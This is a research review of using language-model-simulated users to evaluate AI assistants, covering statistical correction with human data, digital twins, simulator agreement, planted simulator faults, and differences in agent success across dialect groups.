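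Dou and colleagues paid $5.33 for a human tutoring session and 9 cents for a simulated one. At those prices, a developer with 200 human sessions would pay $198 to simulate them and 2,000 others. If the correlation between simulated and human results is 0.6, this is equivalent to adding 97 human sessions, which would cost about $517. If the correlation is 0.3, it is equivalent to adding 18, which would cost about $95, so running the extra human sessions would be cheaper.

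### Results from surveys

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the method on three questions from large American surveys: what people had eaten the day before, how their standard of living compared with their parents', and how well Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of decisions. The researchers produced simulated answers in four ways, two with prompts and two with further training, and corrected them with 100 human answers.

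Without correction, the estimates were off by 35% to 86% on average, depending on the method. With a tuned weight on the simulated answers, they were off by 3% to 5%. Most of this improvement probably came from asking 100 people, since the tuned weights averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, which kept the estimates close to the human average. Tuning the weight increased the effective sample size by 1% to 7% on average, and by 14% at best. A fixed weight of 1 reduced it from 100 people to between 57 and 68.

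The researchers also looked at how to divide 1,000 human answers between training the simulator and correcting it. On the food survey, the error was lowest when 200 went to training and 800 to correction.

Broska and others found a similar result in a much larger study, which combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The effective sample size rose to at most 11,275, roughly what a correlation of 0.35 would produce. *This human study did not involve human subjects* attributes such modest gains partly to people often answering the same question differently on different days. It suggests that simulated answers may help more with labelling text, where people agree more. The shop's simulator might save more when it labels transcripts than when it predicts what customers think of a new returns policy.

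### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulator of one person, based on that person's earlier answers. Twins should suit this method well, because the gain depends on predicting how individuals differ. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested them on Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. The dataset's GPT-4.1 mini twins had predicted held-out answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of people's own consistency when they answered again.

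Wang and colleagues used 12 psychology experiments from the dataset, each with two conditions. A twin that reproduces the average difference between the conditions doesn't help, because the correction already takes that difference from the human data. If half the shop's customers try version A and half version B, a twin helps only if it predicts which customers will be more satisfied than others using the same version. The researchers therefore calculated the correlation within each condition. The table shows four of the experiments, with effects in standard deviations.

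| Experiment | Effect among people | Effect among twins | Correlation within conditions | Largest possible gain in sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0% |
| Anchoring | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 | 0% |
| Myside bias | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 | 3% |
| Proportion dominance | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 | 7% |

The framing experiment tests whether the wording of a choice changes people's decisions. The twins reproduced the human effect fairly well but couldn't reduce the number of people needed. The proportion dominance experiment tests the tendency to respond more to percentages than to absolute numbers. The twins got the direction of this effect wrong but were more useful here than in any other experiment. The median correlation over the 12 experiments was 0.028.

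The researchers then tested whether twins could make up for the missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned sample. This requires a squared correlation above 0.1, or a correlation of at least 0.32. With the full-sized studies, twins never made up the shortfall in 500 random draws for each experiment. With a planned sample of 128, they appeared to do so in 17.8% of draws for proportion dominance. But the variance fell by only 2.9% in those draws, and making up the shortfall takes about 11%, so many of the apparent successes probably came from chance overestimates of the correlation.

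A person's history may not help much to predict how they react to a puzzle about percentages. Wang and colleagues therefore added a study in which Democrats and Republicans rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them, since party membership should help to predict those answers. Of six models, GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, at 0.22, which is about as useful as adding 5% more human participants. Newer models came closer to the average human results in all three model families, but the correlation rose in only two. None of the six is among today's strongest models, and their successors could do better, but the Qwen results show that a model can get closer to the averages without getting better at predicting how individuals differ.

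### Small groups

A correction that is accurate for customers overall can be wrong for some groups. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to the food survey, the error fell in six of the seven groups they examined. For men it fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but for women it rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. A single shift can't fit two groups if the simulator is wrong about them by different amounts.

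The shop could correct each group separately, but each group would need its own human answers. If 5% of its customers are blind, a random sample of 200 includes about ten of them, too few to estimate the best weight reliably. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that estimating the weight from the same small sample can make the result less precise than using the human answers alone, and always does if the true correlation is zero. For normally distributed data, Song and colleagues give the break-even point as a correlation of 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.07 for 200 answers and 0.35 for ten.

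The shop could invite extra blind customers and give each of their answers less weight in the overall average. That works, but these customers are the hardest to recruit. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) makes the related point that researchers most want to simulate groups about whom they have little human data, and that these are also the groups for which they can least tell whether a simulation is right.

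### New versions without human data

The correction requires human answers about the thing under study. If the shop has human answers only about the current version of its assistant, it can't assume that the simulator will make the same errors with the next version.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, examined what it would take to carry a correction over to a new experiment. The three researchers, who work at the music service Spotify, start from past A/B tests and learn what human result usually goes with a given simulated one. They then apply that relationship to a new test that has only simulated users. This requires two assumptions:

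- The simulated response must capture everything about the change that affects people. If the new assistant takes ten seconds longer to reply and the simulated customers don't notice the wait, the correction can't account for it.
- The relationship between simulated and human responses must be the same in the new test as in the old ones.

Past tests can show the first assumption fails, but passing them doesn't prove it will hold for a new change. Persson and colleagues point out that the assumptions are hardest to defend where simulation would save the most, as with a change nobody has tried before.

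They tested the method on headlines from the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same article. In 417 of these tests, one headline was phrased as a question and the other wasn't. Question headlines lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o mini's predictions, averaged over ten per headline to reduce random noise, showed a fall of 0.045 points, 39% of the real effect. Two flexible statistical methods, trained on other Upworthy tests to relate the model's predictions to real clicks, produced corrected estimates of a 0.072 and a 0.079 point fall.

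The researchers describe the gap as closed because the remaining differences are within sampling error, but the corrected effects are still only 62% and 68% of the human effect. The case was also fairly easy, since the correction came from the same website and the same kind of headline.

Wang and colleagues measured the models' errors on the people in the study of party attitudes, then used those errors to correct predictions for another group, 1,387 people from Twin-2K-500. With 500 human answers, GPT-5.4's average distance from the original study's results fell from 26.5 points to 3.7. Llama 4 Scout's fell only from 39.9 to 29.5, and most of that improvement came from the first 25 answers. But the second group had never answered these questions, so nobody knows whether the original results are true of them. When the researchers estimated the weight from the available human answers, the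 correction often made the results less precise.

Persson and colleagues recommend a small human pilot for each change. They weigh the cost of the pilot against the expected cost of a wrong launch, which is the number of affected users times the loss per user times the chance of a serious error. The shop might skip the pilot for a new greeting, but it should run a large one before letting the assistant refuse refunds.

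### Conversations

A simulator that labels a finished transcript evaluates the same chat the customer did, but when it plays the customer, its conversation differs from the real one after the first message.

The shop can still use the correction if it treats a whole task as one item. People attempt a random selection of tasks, the simulator attempts all of them, and the shop compares the success rates. The estimate stays centred on the human value, but the correlation between human and simulated results is likely to be lower, because the person and the simulator hold separate conversations that share only the task. Kirk and colleagues found that agreement fell by half when GPT-4o held its own conversations instead of judging transcripts of human ones.

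Correcting the success rate also doesn't change the simulated conversations. If the shop trains its assistant on simulated customers who are too polite, they will still be too polite after the shop has measured the error. Training also changes the assistant, which changes the simulator's errors, so a correction measured at the start may be wrong by the end. The shop would need to collect new human answers during training.

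### Agreement among simulators

Human answers would be unnecessary if comparing several simulators were enough to catch their errors. Seshadri and colleagues advise reporting results from several simulator models. They found that the same agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or 4.5 played the customer.

Some developers already rely on such comparisons. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) used only simulated users in twelve studies for companies, and repeated some of the studies with other models. In one study, simulated drivers cancelled a stop on their route with the help of a car assistant. The assistant met the drivers' preferences more often when they volunteered them than when they waited to be asked. This was true with every model, but the difference ranged from 18 to 44 percentage points. Zhu and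 colleagues present their results as hypotheses to test with people.

Agreement among simulators can be misleading when they share an error. Suppose three simulators estimate that 88%, 89% and 90% of customers are satisfied with the shop's assistant, when the real figure is 70%. The estimates differ by two points at most, but all are about 19 points too high. If the simulators also estimate 78%, 79% and 80% for a second version whose real figure is 60%, they are still right that the first version is ten points better, because the shared error cancels in the comparison.

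Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, measured how common this is. Six language models answered 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their average with real survey results. An estimate counted as wrong if it was off by more than ten percentage points, and as undecided if sampling error made this unclear. Zerhoudi then paired wrong estimates with right ones and checked how often the models disagreed more about the wrong one. They did so in 71% of pairs when the estimate was the share of people in one country choosing an answer, and in 87% when it was the difference between two countries, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

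Breaking down the errors explains the gap. All six models shared 58% of the error variance, which disagreement between them can't reveal. About two thirds of that shared part was the same in every country, so it cancelled out when Zerhoudi compared countries.

A few human answers reduced the error in simulated ones, which agreement between models couldn't do. Zerhoudi measured the average error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five, which cut their average error from 19.4 to 12.9 points. The models disagreed exactly as much as before, because the correction was the same for every model.

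Disagreement between simulators was still useful for deciding what to check first. Excluding undecided cases, 63.7% of comparisons between countries were wrong. Setting aside the fifth with the most disagreement for people to answer lowered the error rate among the rest to 54.8%. That is still too high to trust the remaining estimates just because the simulators agreed, at least by this ten-point standard.

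These were single answers to opinion questions, mostly from older models. For the shop's assistants, the shared error would cancel only if the simulators improved every version's results equally, and simulated customers who are too patient probably improve a slow assistant's results more than a fast one's. The cross-simulator tests of trained assistants have the same weakness. Zerhoudi also studied conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. All the simulators overstated people's engagement so uniformly that disagreement between simulators couldn't be tested as a warning sign.

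## Does agreement with people guarantee the right conclusion?

Most checks on simulated users measure how close they come to people, either in individual verdicts or in behaviour. Developers then use the simulators to compare or train systems, assuming that simulators close to people will lead to the same conclusions as people would. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) write in *CUEing User Simulators* that earlier work often treats natural behaviour as a strong sign that a simulator will give correct results. For example, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* that conclusions from unlifelike simulators may not carry over to real users. They count a simulated conversation as usable if it covers at least 80% of the task, ends properly, sounds natural and avoids a few basic errors. Their trained simulator, UserLM-2.0, met this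 standard 46.2% of the time, against 14.1% for the best earlier one. The standard doesn't require the conversation to lead to the right verdict on the assistant.

Researchers who judge a simulator by how well it serves its intended use deny that a close resemblance to real people is enough. Both sides would presumably accept that a perfect copy of the shop's customers would lead to the right conclusions. But all available simulators are imperfect copies, and the two sides disagree about those.

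### Errors that point one way

Suppose people compare the shop's assistants A and B on 1,000 requests and prefer A 520 times. Two simulators then judge the same 1,000 pairs of replies.

| | Skewed simulator | Balanced simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice as people | 900 | 650 |
| People chose A, simulator chose B | 80 | 175 |
| People chose B, simulator chose A | 20 | 175 |
| Simulator's total for A | 460 | 520 |
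| Winner | B | A |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The skewed simulator has excellent label-level validity. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found an average kappa of 0.801 between human annotators and used this as its benchmark for human-level performance. Yet using the skewed simulator leads to choosing the wrong assistant, while using the balanced one leads to the right choice, even though it makes more than three times as many errors.

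The simulated total for A is 520, minus the errors against A, plus the errors in A's favour. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so only the surplus changes the total. Among real people, A leads by 40 votes. Each error moves one vote from one assistant to the other, which changes the lead by two, so 21 uncancelled errors against A are enough to reverse it. A simulator that made only those 21 errors would agree with people 97.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.96, but its votes would still favour B.

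High agreement guarantees the right winner when the lead is large. If people prefer A in more than 600 of the 1,000 pairs, a simulator that gets 100 pairs wrong will still favor A, even if every error goes against A. Agreement of 90% is therefore enough to tell a good assistant from a bad one, but not to separate two that people find almost equally good.

Random errors can also produce the wrong winner, since they rarely cancel as neatly as in the table. A simulator that got each verdict wrong with a probability of 35% would on average reverse 182 of A's votes and 168 of B's, leaving A with 506. B would then win by chance about a third of the time. With 10,000 comparisons and the same 52% preference for A, B would win about 10% of the time. More comparisons would only make the skewed simulator's wrong result look more certain.

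In real data, too, rankings can be good even when agreement with people is low. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five language models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which a real user had already voted. The answers came from nine chatbots, which gives 36 possible pairings of chatbots.

| Judge | Kappa with the user's vote | Kendall's τ | Chatbot pairs in the human order |
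|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 21 |

For 23 pairs of chatbots, people's votes showed a clear winner. Flash-Lite and Haiku each picked that winner for 22 of the pairs, although they agreed poorly with people's votes on individual answer pairs. Their kappas are low partly because each answer pair has only one user's vote, and another user might have voted differently. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear verdict on 14 of the 23 chatbot pairs and was right on seven, no better than chance. Its errors were systematic, because it favoured Anthropic's models much more than human voters did.

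These results also give some support to validating by labels, because the judges with higher kappas were generally better at ranking the chatbots. But there were only five judges, and Han and Kim found that a ranking of nine systems can't show whether a judge's errors are random or systematic.

*Judging the Judges* (2024) compares some judges to a very strict teacher. Such judges could still rank models correctly, because a one-sided error harms a ranking only if it affects one system more than another. Errors were uneven in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), where model judges placed search rankers built on language models above rivals that should have come first.

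### Ten planted faults

Favouring one system is a fault that a simulated user can have while behaving normally in every other way. Zhou and colleagues at UCLA and Arena (a different group from the one that built the User-Sim Index) tested whether existing checks would notice. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, published in November 2026, they deliberately broke a simulator in ten ways:

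1. A language model reads a real session in which someone worked with an agent on, say, a game or a web app. It writes a profile of the user's goal, requirements, style and reasons for stopping.
2. GPT-5.6 Terra plays this user in a new session with an assigned agent. This is the sound replay.
3. The researchers plant one fault in the simulator's setup and run the session again with the same agent and opening message.
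4. They score both replays. A set of measures catches the fault if at least one measure reliably gives the faulty replays a lower score.

They adapted three existing sets of measures to these sessions and tried each one. The SimulatorArena measures come from Dou and colleagues' study of tutoring and writing, the VISTA measures from a toolkit for simulating users, and the SWE-Together measures from a benchmark for coding agents.

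| What the faulty user does | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuses one agent's errors and praises it more | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Stays dissatisfied however good the work is | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Accepts broken work | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Stops after about half the real user's messages | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| States every requirement at the start | Caught | Caught | Caught |
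| Pursues a different goal | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Forgets requirements after the opening message | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Writes in a different style | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Helps to debug the agent's work | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Switches to another language | Caught | Caught | Missed |

SimulatorArena's and SWE-Together's measures each caught six faults and VISTA's caught five. Zhou and colleagues' own measures caught all ten.

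None of the three existing sets of measures detected favouritism. The biased user keeps the same goal, requirements and writing style, so most measures of fidelity miss the bias, although it changes the agents' scores and ranks. Zhou and colleagues detected it by comparing the simulated ranking of agents with a reference ranking. Kendall's τ between the two fell by 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.08. The ranking from SimulatorArena's ratings of the agents also worsened slightly, by 0.03, but that interval included zero, so the difference between detecting the bias and missing it was small.

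The difference was clearer when the researchers compared whole sets of replays. When all the favoured agent's replays were biased, the ranking measure scored the sound set higher 99% of the time, compared with 64% for the best existing measure. When only a tenth were biased, the ranking measure scored the sound set higher 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

The existing measures did worse still with users who accepted broken work. Over whole sets of replays, the combined scores from SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together almost always ranked users with this fault above sound ones. In single pairs, the sound replay ranked higher only 34% of the time with SimulatorArena's combined score, 37% with VISTA's and 29% with SWE-Together's. Part of the reason is that SWE-Together's score falls when a user corrects the agent or sounds frustrated. SimulatorArena's rating of the interaction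 was also about one point higher when the user accepted everything. Such measures make sense for judging an agent, since people complain less when the work is good. But a developer who used them to select simulated conversations for training would tend to keep those in which the user approved an app that didn't work.

### Why stopping early looked lifelike

Some faults also raised scores on Zhou and colleagues' own measures of behaviour across the whole population of users. One measure, calculated as 100 × (1 − total variation distance), compares how often real and simulated users do things such as report a bug, ask for a change or tell the agent to proceed. Users whom the researchers cut off early scored 18 points higher on it than users in the sound replays.

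This happened because the sound simulator wrote more messages than real users did. Suppose real customers send the shop's assistant seven messages on average and simulated ones send 14. Cutting each simulated conversation in half gives the right average but removes the part where customers check the work and ask for corrections. Liu and colleagues warned about this kind of coincidence, in which two errors cancel out.

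In about 87% of comparisons, the same measure scored simulated users who favoured one agent as better than the sound simulator. It also usually gave better scores to sets in which between a tenth and a half of the users accepted broken work, and gave worse scores only when all of them accepted it. The sound simulator's users probably complained more than real people do, so adding some who never complained would have brought the average closer to the human one.

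Reading the conversations didn't reliably reveal which replays were faulty. People shown a sound replay beside a faulty one identified the faulty replay 56% of the time, counting "unsure" as half right, and 53% of the time when the fault was favouritism.

Similar failures occurred without any planted fault. One real user asked for a YouTube channel package with a logo and a banner. In the replays, one agent delivered both as image files, while another delivered only written prompts for making the images elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect". In another replay, the simulated user changed the topic of the channel they were planning, but measures from VISTA and SWE-Together still gave the highest score for keeping to the goal.

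The perfect score of ten is less impressive than it looks, because Zhou and colleagues chose the faults themselves and built their measures around the same principles. Using many measures also gave them more chances to catch each fault. The score is also based on averages over many replays. In single pairs, the best measure for each fault scored the sound replay higher only 53% to 75% of the time. The evidence that fidelity scores can reward bad simulators is stronger, because the researchers found the problem in their own scores too.

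### Six simulators and nine agents

Zhou and colleagues then compared six working simulators on 351 real sessions. Three were models playing users from the researchers' profiles. Two followed the published methods of SimulatorArena and τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The sixth, MIMESIS-9B, was trained as a simulator. The researchers gave each simulator three scores from 0 to 100, one for ranking nine agents correctly, one for resembling the population of users, and one for keeping to the individual user's goal, requirements and character.

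| Simulator | Ranking agents | Population | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena's method, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Profiles, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| Profiles, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profiles, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench's method, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

The simulator that ranked agents best was not the most faithful on either measure. SimulatorArena's method put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the reference order (Kendall's τ = 0.67), while Claude Sonnet 5, the most faithful at population level, put 26 in that order (τ = 0.44). Spearman's correlation with the ranking scores, calculated from the table, is −0.06 for population scores and 0.49 for individual scores, so matching individual users may matter more for ranking than matching the population. Six simulators are too few to be sure of either figure.

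The four-pair difference between the two leading simulators could also be due to chance. The ranking score combines the order of the agents with the size of the gaps between them, and the published figures imply that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly closer on the gaps. A developer who wanted to know how much better one agent was than another might therefore have reason to choose Claude Sonnet 5 over the simulator that ordered the agents better.

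The reference ranking is a larger weakness. It came from about 1,000 other real sessions per agent, but nobody asked those users which agent they preferred. Instead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the reactions of both the real and the simulated users. If it mislabelled polite impatience as approval in both groups, the two rankings would look more alike. The satisfaction formula adds a point when a user accepts the work or stops, and subtracts one when the user corrects or rejects it, so a person who gives up in disgust adds a point by stopping. The comparison shows how well the simulators reproduce the model's labels for real users, which may differ from what those users thought.

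The researchers also built both the scoring system and three of the competitors. Claude Sonnet 5 with their profiles had the highest overall score, at 70 against 69 for SimulatorArena's method. But another group's simulator came first for ranking under their scoring system, so bias towards their own work can't easily explain that result.

### Lifelike users and wrong success rates

Kantharuban and Mueller compared fidelity with outcomes that didn't depend on a model's estimate of user satisfaction. They used 483 of the human conversations collected for the User-Sim Index. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 61% of them according to the benchmark's own check. Simulated users then attempted the same tasks with the same agent.

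The simulators got their personas in different ways. One had only the benchmark's normal instructions. PPol uses a program that develops personas until the simulated users resemble people on a set of behavioural measures. RealUserSim extracts a profile from a real conversation. Kantharuban and Mueller's own method, CUE, turns a real conversation into numbers that represent the user's behaviour and style. A small model then turns those numbers into short instructions, such as "keep replies brief", and the simulator is also given examples of similar users' writing.

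Claude Sonnet 5 judged how lifelike each simulator was by comparing a real conversation with a simulated one and trying to pick the human. The table shows how many percentage points its accuracy was from chance, where 0 means it couldn't tell them apart and 50 means it always could. The error is the gap between the simulated and human success rates, also in percentage points. The simulators imitated particular users from the study where the method allowed it.

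| Persona | GPT-5.4 Mini: spotted | Error | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite: spotted | Error | Llama 3.1 8B: spotted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 9 | 38 | 21 | 44 | 21 |
| PPol | 9 | 22 | 17 | 34 | 18 | 45 |
| RealUserSim | 24 | 11 | 32 | 32 | 30 | 43 |
| CUE | 18 | 9 | 14 | 12 | 22 | 35 |

With GPT-5.4 Mini, PPol's users were the hardest to tell from people, but the agent succeeded with only 39% of them. Users without a persona were easy to spot, yet the agent succeeded with 70% of them, which was much closer to the human figure. CUE's users were far harder to tell from people than those without a persona, and the agent's success rate with them was also 70%. With all three models, PPol's users were the hardest or second hardest to spot, but PPol had the largest error of the four methods.

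PPol's users sounded human but were worse at completing their tasks. A language model sorted the failures by cause, after a researcher had checked its categories on 300 examples. With GPT-5.4 Mini, it attributed 53% of the failures with PPol to the user, compared with 29% without a persona and 21% with real people. User errors included stopping too early and giving wrong details. A simulator like that would make an agent look worse because of mistakes the agent didn't make.

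A comparison on SimulatorArena's writing tasks produced a similar split. With GPT-5.4 Mini, ratings of conversation quality differed from those of the matching human conversations by 1.33 points out of 10 for CUE and 1.39 for RealUserSim. For the quality of the finished document, the differences were 2.21 and 5.80. A developer who looked only at the conversation ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two simulators.

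With Gemini, CUE was both the most lifelike method and the most accurate. But more lifelike simulated users can also reproduce mistakes that less lifelike ones avoid. In one task, a customer wanted the cheapest suitable earbuds among those already in the order. The real person and the user simulated with CUE both approved a cheaper pair from outside the order, while the simulated user without a persona kept to the instruction. However, CUE's user made the right choice in the other two runs, so the match may have been luck.

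These results show that the most lifelike simulator can give the worst estimate of a success rate. They don't show that it would rank agents badly, because the main comparison used only one agent. Kantharuban and Mueller acknowledge this and call for human studies with several agents.

### An experiment that could settle it

Zhou and colleagues compared nine agents but relied on a language model's reading of users' reactions. Kantharuban and Mueller used the outcomes of human conversations, but mainly with one agent. Evidence from other studies is also hard to combine. One trained simulator came last on the User-Sim Index and a different one produced the best assistants in Suh and colleagues' experiment, but nobody has tested the same large group of simulators in both ways.

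A more decisive study could work as follows:

1. Real people use 20 agents for tasks of their own, and say afterwards whether each agent succeeded. Some of the agents should be close in quality.
2. About 20 simulators, from crude to very lifelike, attempt the same tasks with the same agents and also judge the human conversations.
3. On ten of the agents, the researchers measure each simulator's agreement with people's verdicts, its behavioural fidelity, and how much its errors favour some agents over others.
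4. They test which of these measurements best predicts how well each simulator ranks the other ten agents.

A second group of people would provide the human ceiling. If agreement or fidelity on the first ten agents predicted good rankings of the rest, developers would have a reason to rely on those cheaper checks. If the only predictor was how much the simulator's errors favoured some agents over others, developers would need human verdicts on several agents before trusting any simulator's ranking.

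The cost depends mostly on how close the agents' success rates are. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 60% and 70%, researchers need about 350 human conversations per agent. For 60% and 64%, they need about 2,300. At the $5.33 that Dou and colleagues paid for a tutoring session, testing 20 agents would cost roughly $37,000 for the larger difference and $245,000 for the smaller one.

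An easier first step would be to add the two kinds of error from the worked example to a single simulator. Researchers could reverse a growing share of its verdicts, at random in one version and always against the same agent in the other, and measure how far each validation score falls before the ranking changes.

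## Which people and which systems does a validation cover?

Simulated users are mainly useful for new assistants that few real customers have tried, for new tasks, and for representing people who took no part in the validation. A good validation result therefore has to carry over to these cases.

Suppose 85% of the shop's customers write standard English, and the assistant succeeds with 80% of them but only 60% of the others. Its overall success rate is then 77%. A simulator that estimates 78% would pass almost any check against the customers as a whole, but its estimate would be 18 points too high for the smaller group.

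### Speakers of different dialects

Seshadri and colleagues looked for such differences among people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who played customers in τ-bench's online shop. The researchers ran each of the shop's tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then sorted the tasks into six groups by number of successes. They chose three tasks from each group, 18 in all. Each participant attempted two tasks from the harder half and two from the easier half, again with GPT-4o as the agent. The instructions left out the customers' names and personality traits so participants would write as they normally do.

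The American participants described themselves as White speakers of Standard American English (SAE) or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Each group shared an age range and a dialect or country. Most groups had about 40 people, but the oldest group of AAVE speakers had only 22.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
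| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| SAE, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| SAE, 18 to 34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| AAVE, 18 to 34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference in success between the two dialects remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant. The simulated customer had no stated dialect or country, so all the calibration errors come from the same simulated results and vary only because the agent did better with some people than with others.

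SAE and AAVE speakers were similar on the usual behavioural averages. They wrote 12.6 and 12.4 words per message, and were polite in 19.1% and 19.7% of their messages. These averages would not have revealed that the agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong model, in 25.2% of conversations with SAE speakers and 39.0% of those with AAVE speakers. Dialect itself may not have caused this difference, since the two groups also differed in race and perhaps in other ways that the researchers didn't measure.

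Giving the simulated customer an identity didn't reliably reduce the calibration error. Adding a typical Indian name and saying that the customer was from Mumbai lowered the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points. The equivalent change raised the error by 8.6 points for Kenya and hardly affected it for Nigeria.

### The error of a perfect simulator

Some of the calibration error probably comes from how the researchers grouped the tasks. Seshadri and colleagues don't discuss this problem, and the following calculation is not theirs. Suppose the agent succeeds on a task 20% of the time with both simulated and real customers. The chance that it fails all five simulated runs is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The task then goes into the group with a simulated success rate of zero. Real customers still succeed 20% of the time, so the simulator appears to underestimate success by 20 points even though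 it is perfectly accurate. Similarly, the simulator appears to overestimate success on tasks where the agent succeeds in all five simulated runs by luck.

If the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, those with k successes in five runs would have an average true rate of

(k + 1) / 7

which is 14% for the zero group and 86% for the group that always succeeded. A perfect simulator would then have a calibration error of about 9 points. The figure would be lower if the agent nearly always or nearly never succeeded on most tasks, and chance differences between participants would raise it. The error of 11.7 points for SAE speakers may therefore be mostly an artefact, but the 20.3 points for AAVE speakers are harder to explain in this way.

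The same problem affects another result. When the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty group, which they took as a sign that difficulty depends on the instructions. But if the tasks' success rates were evenly spread, repeating the five runs with the same instructions would also move about 11 tasks. The less polite customer also reduced the calibration error for AAVE speakers by 4.9 points and raised it for SAE speakers by 2.4, but changes of this size could be due to chance.

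The 11-point gap in the agent's success between the two dialects doesn't depend on how the tasks were grouped, because it comes entirely from conversations with people. The grouping also can't explain why the simulator overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks. In the group with 60% simulated success, the expected rate among people would be about 57% if the simulator were perfect, but the American participants reached 39.0%. But each group had only three tasks, so a single unusual task could account for much of that difference.

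### Too hard on some tasks, too easy on most

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated customers understate an agent's success on the hardest tasks. Zhou and colleagues, in the User-Sim Index study, conclude that simulated customers make tests too easy. Both can be true. In the zero group, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with the American participants, well above the simulated rate. But across all six groups, success averaged 50.0% with simulated customers and 45.2% with the Americans. Without the zero group, the published averages imply 60% for simulated customers and 48% for the Americans.

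The full benchmark contains far more easy tasks than the balanced sample of 18. The agent succeeded on 67.8% of all 115 retail tasks when GPT-4o played the customer. An overall success rate therefore mostly reflects tasks on which simulated customers are too easy, and Zhou's group found the inflation in this kind of figure.

Part of the understatement on the hardest tasks comes from the selection effect, since the researchers chose these tasks because the simulated customer had failed at them. The rest may be real, because a model that misreads an awkward instruction may misread it in every run, while people misread it in different ways and some get it right. Zhou's group defined a task's difficulty by its average success rate across all 31 simulators, so a task couldn't count as hard just because one model had five unlucky runs.

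Human and simulated customers also failed for different reasons. The researchers in the four-country study read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the human failures and 40.0% of the simulated ones. These percentages are less certain than the success rates. Kantharuban and Mueller used a language model to assign blame in Zhou's human conversations and attributed only 21% of the failures to the customer, but both the agent and the method of assigning blame were different.

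### A different model as the customer

An agent's measured success also depends on which model simulates the customer. Seshadri and colleagues had four models each play the customer in all 115 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent each time. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Switching the simulated customer from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 would therefore have raised the same agent's score by about nine percentage points.

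Newer models haven't removed the problem. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested a GPT-5.5 agent with seven simulated customers on 375 tasks from τ²-bench. On the 114 retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 58.8% to 88.6% depending on the simulator. Each simulator attempted each task only once, but a 30-point gap over that many tasks is far too large to be chance. There were no human results, so nobody knows which simulator's figure is closest to the agent's success rate with real customers.

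The effect of changing simulators also depends on the tasks. The agent succeeded on 94.7% of telephone-support tasks whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini played the customer. On retail tasks, its success rate was 85.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 71.9% with GPT-4.1 mini. A developer who compared the two models only on telephone support would have thought them interchangeable. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) similarly found, in an audit of τ-bench, that the effect of changing the simulator's language reversed in a second task domain.

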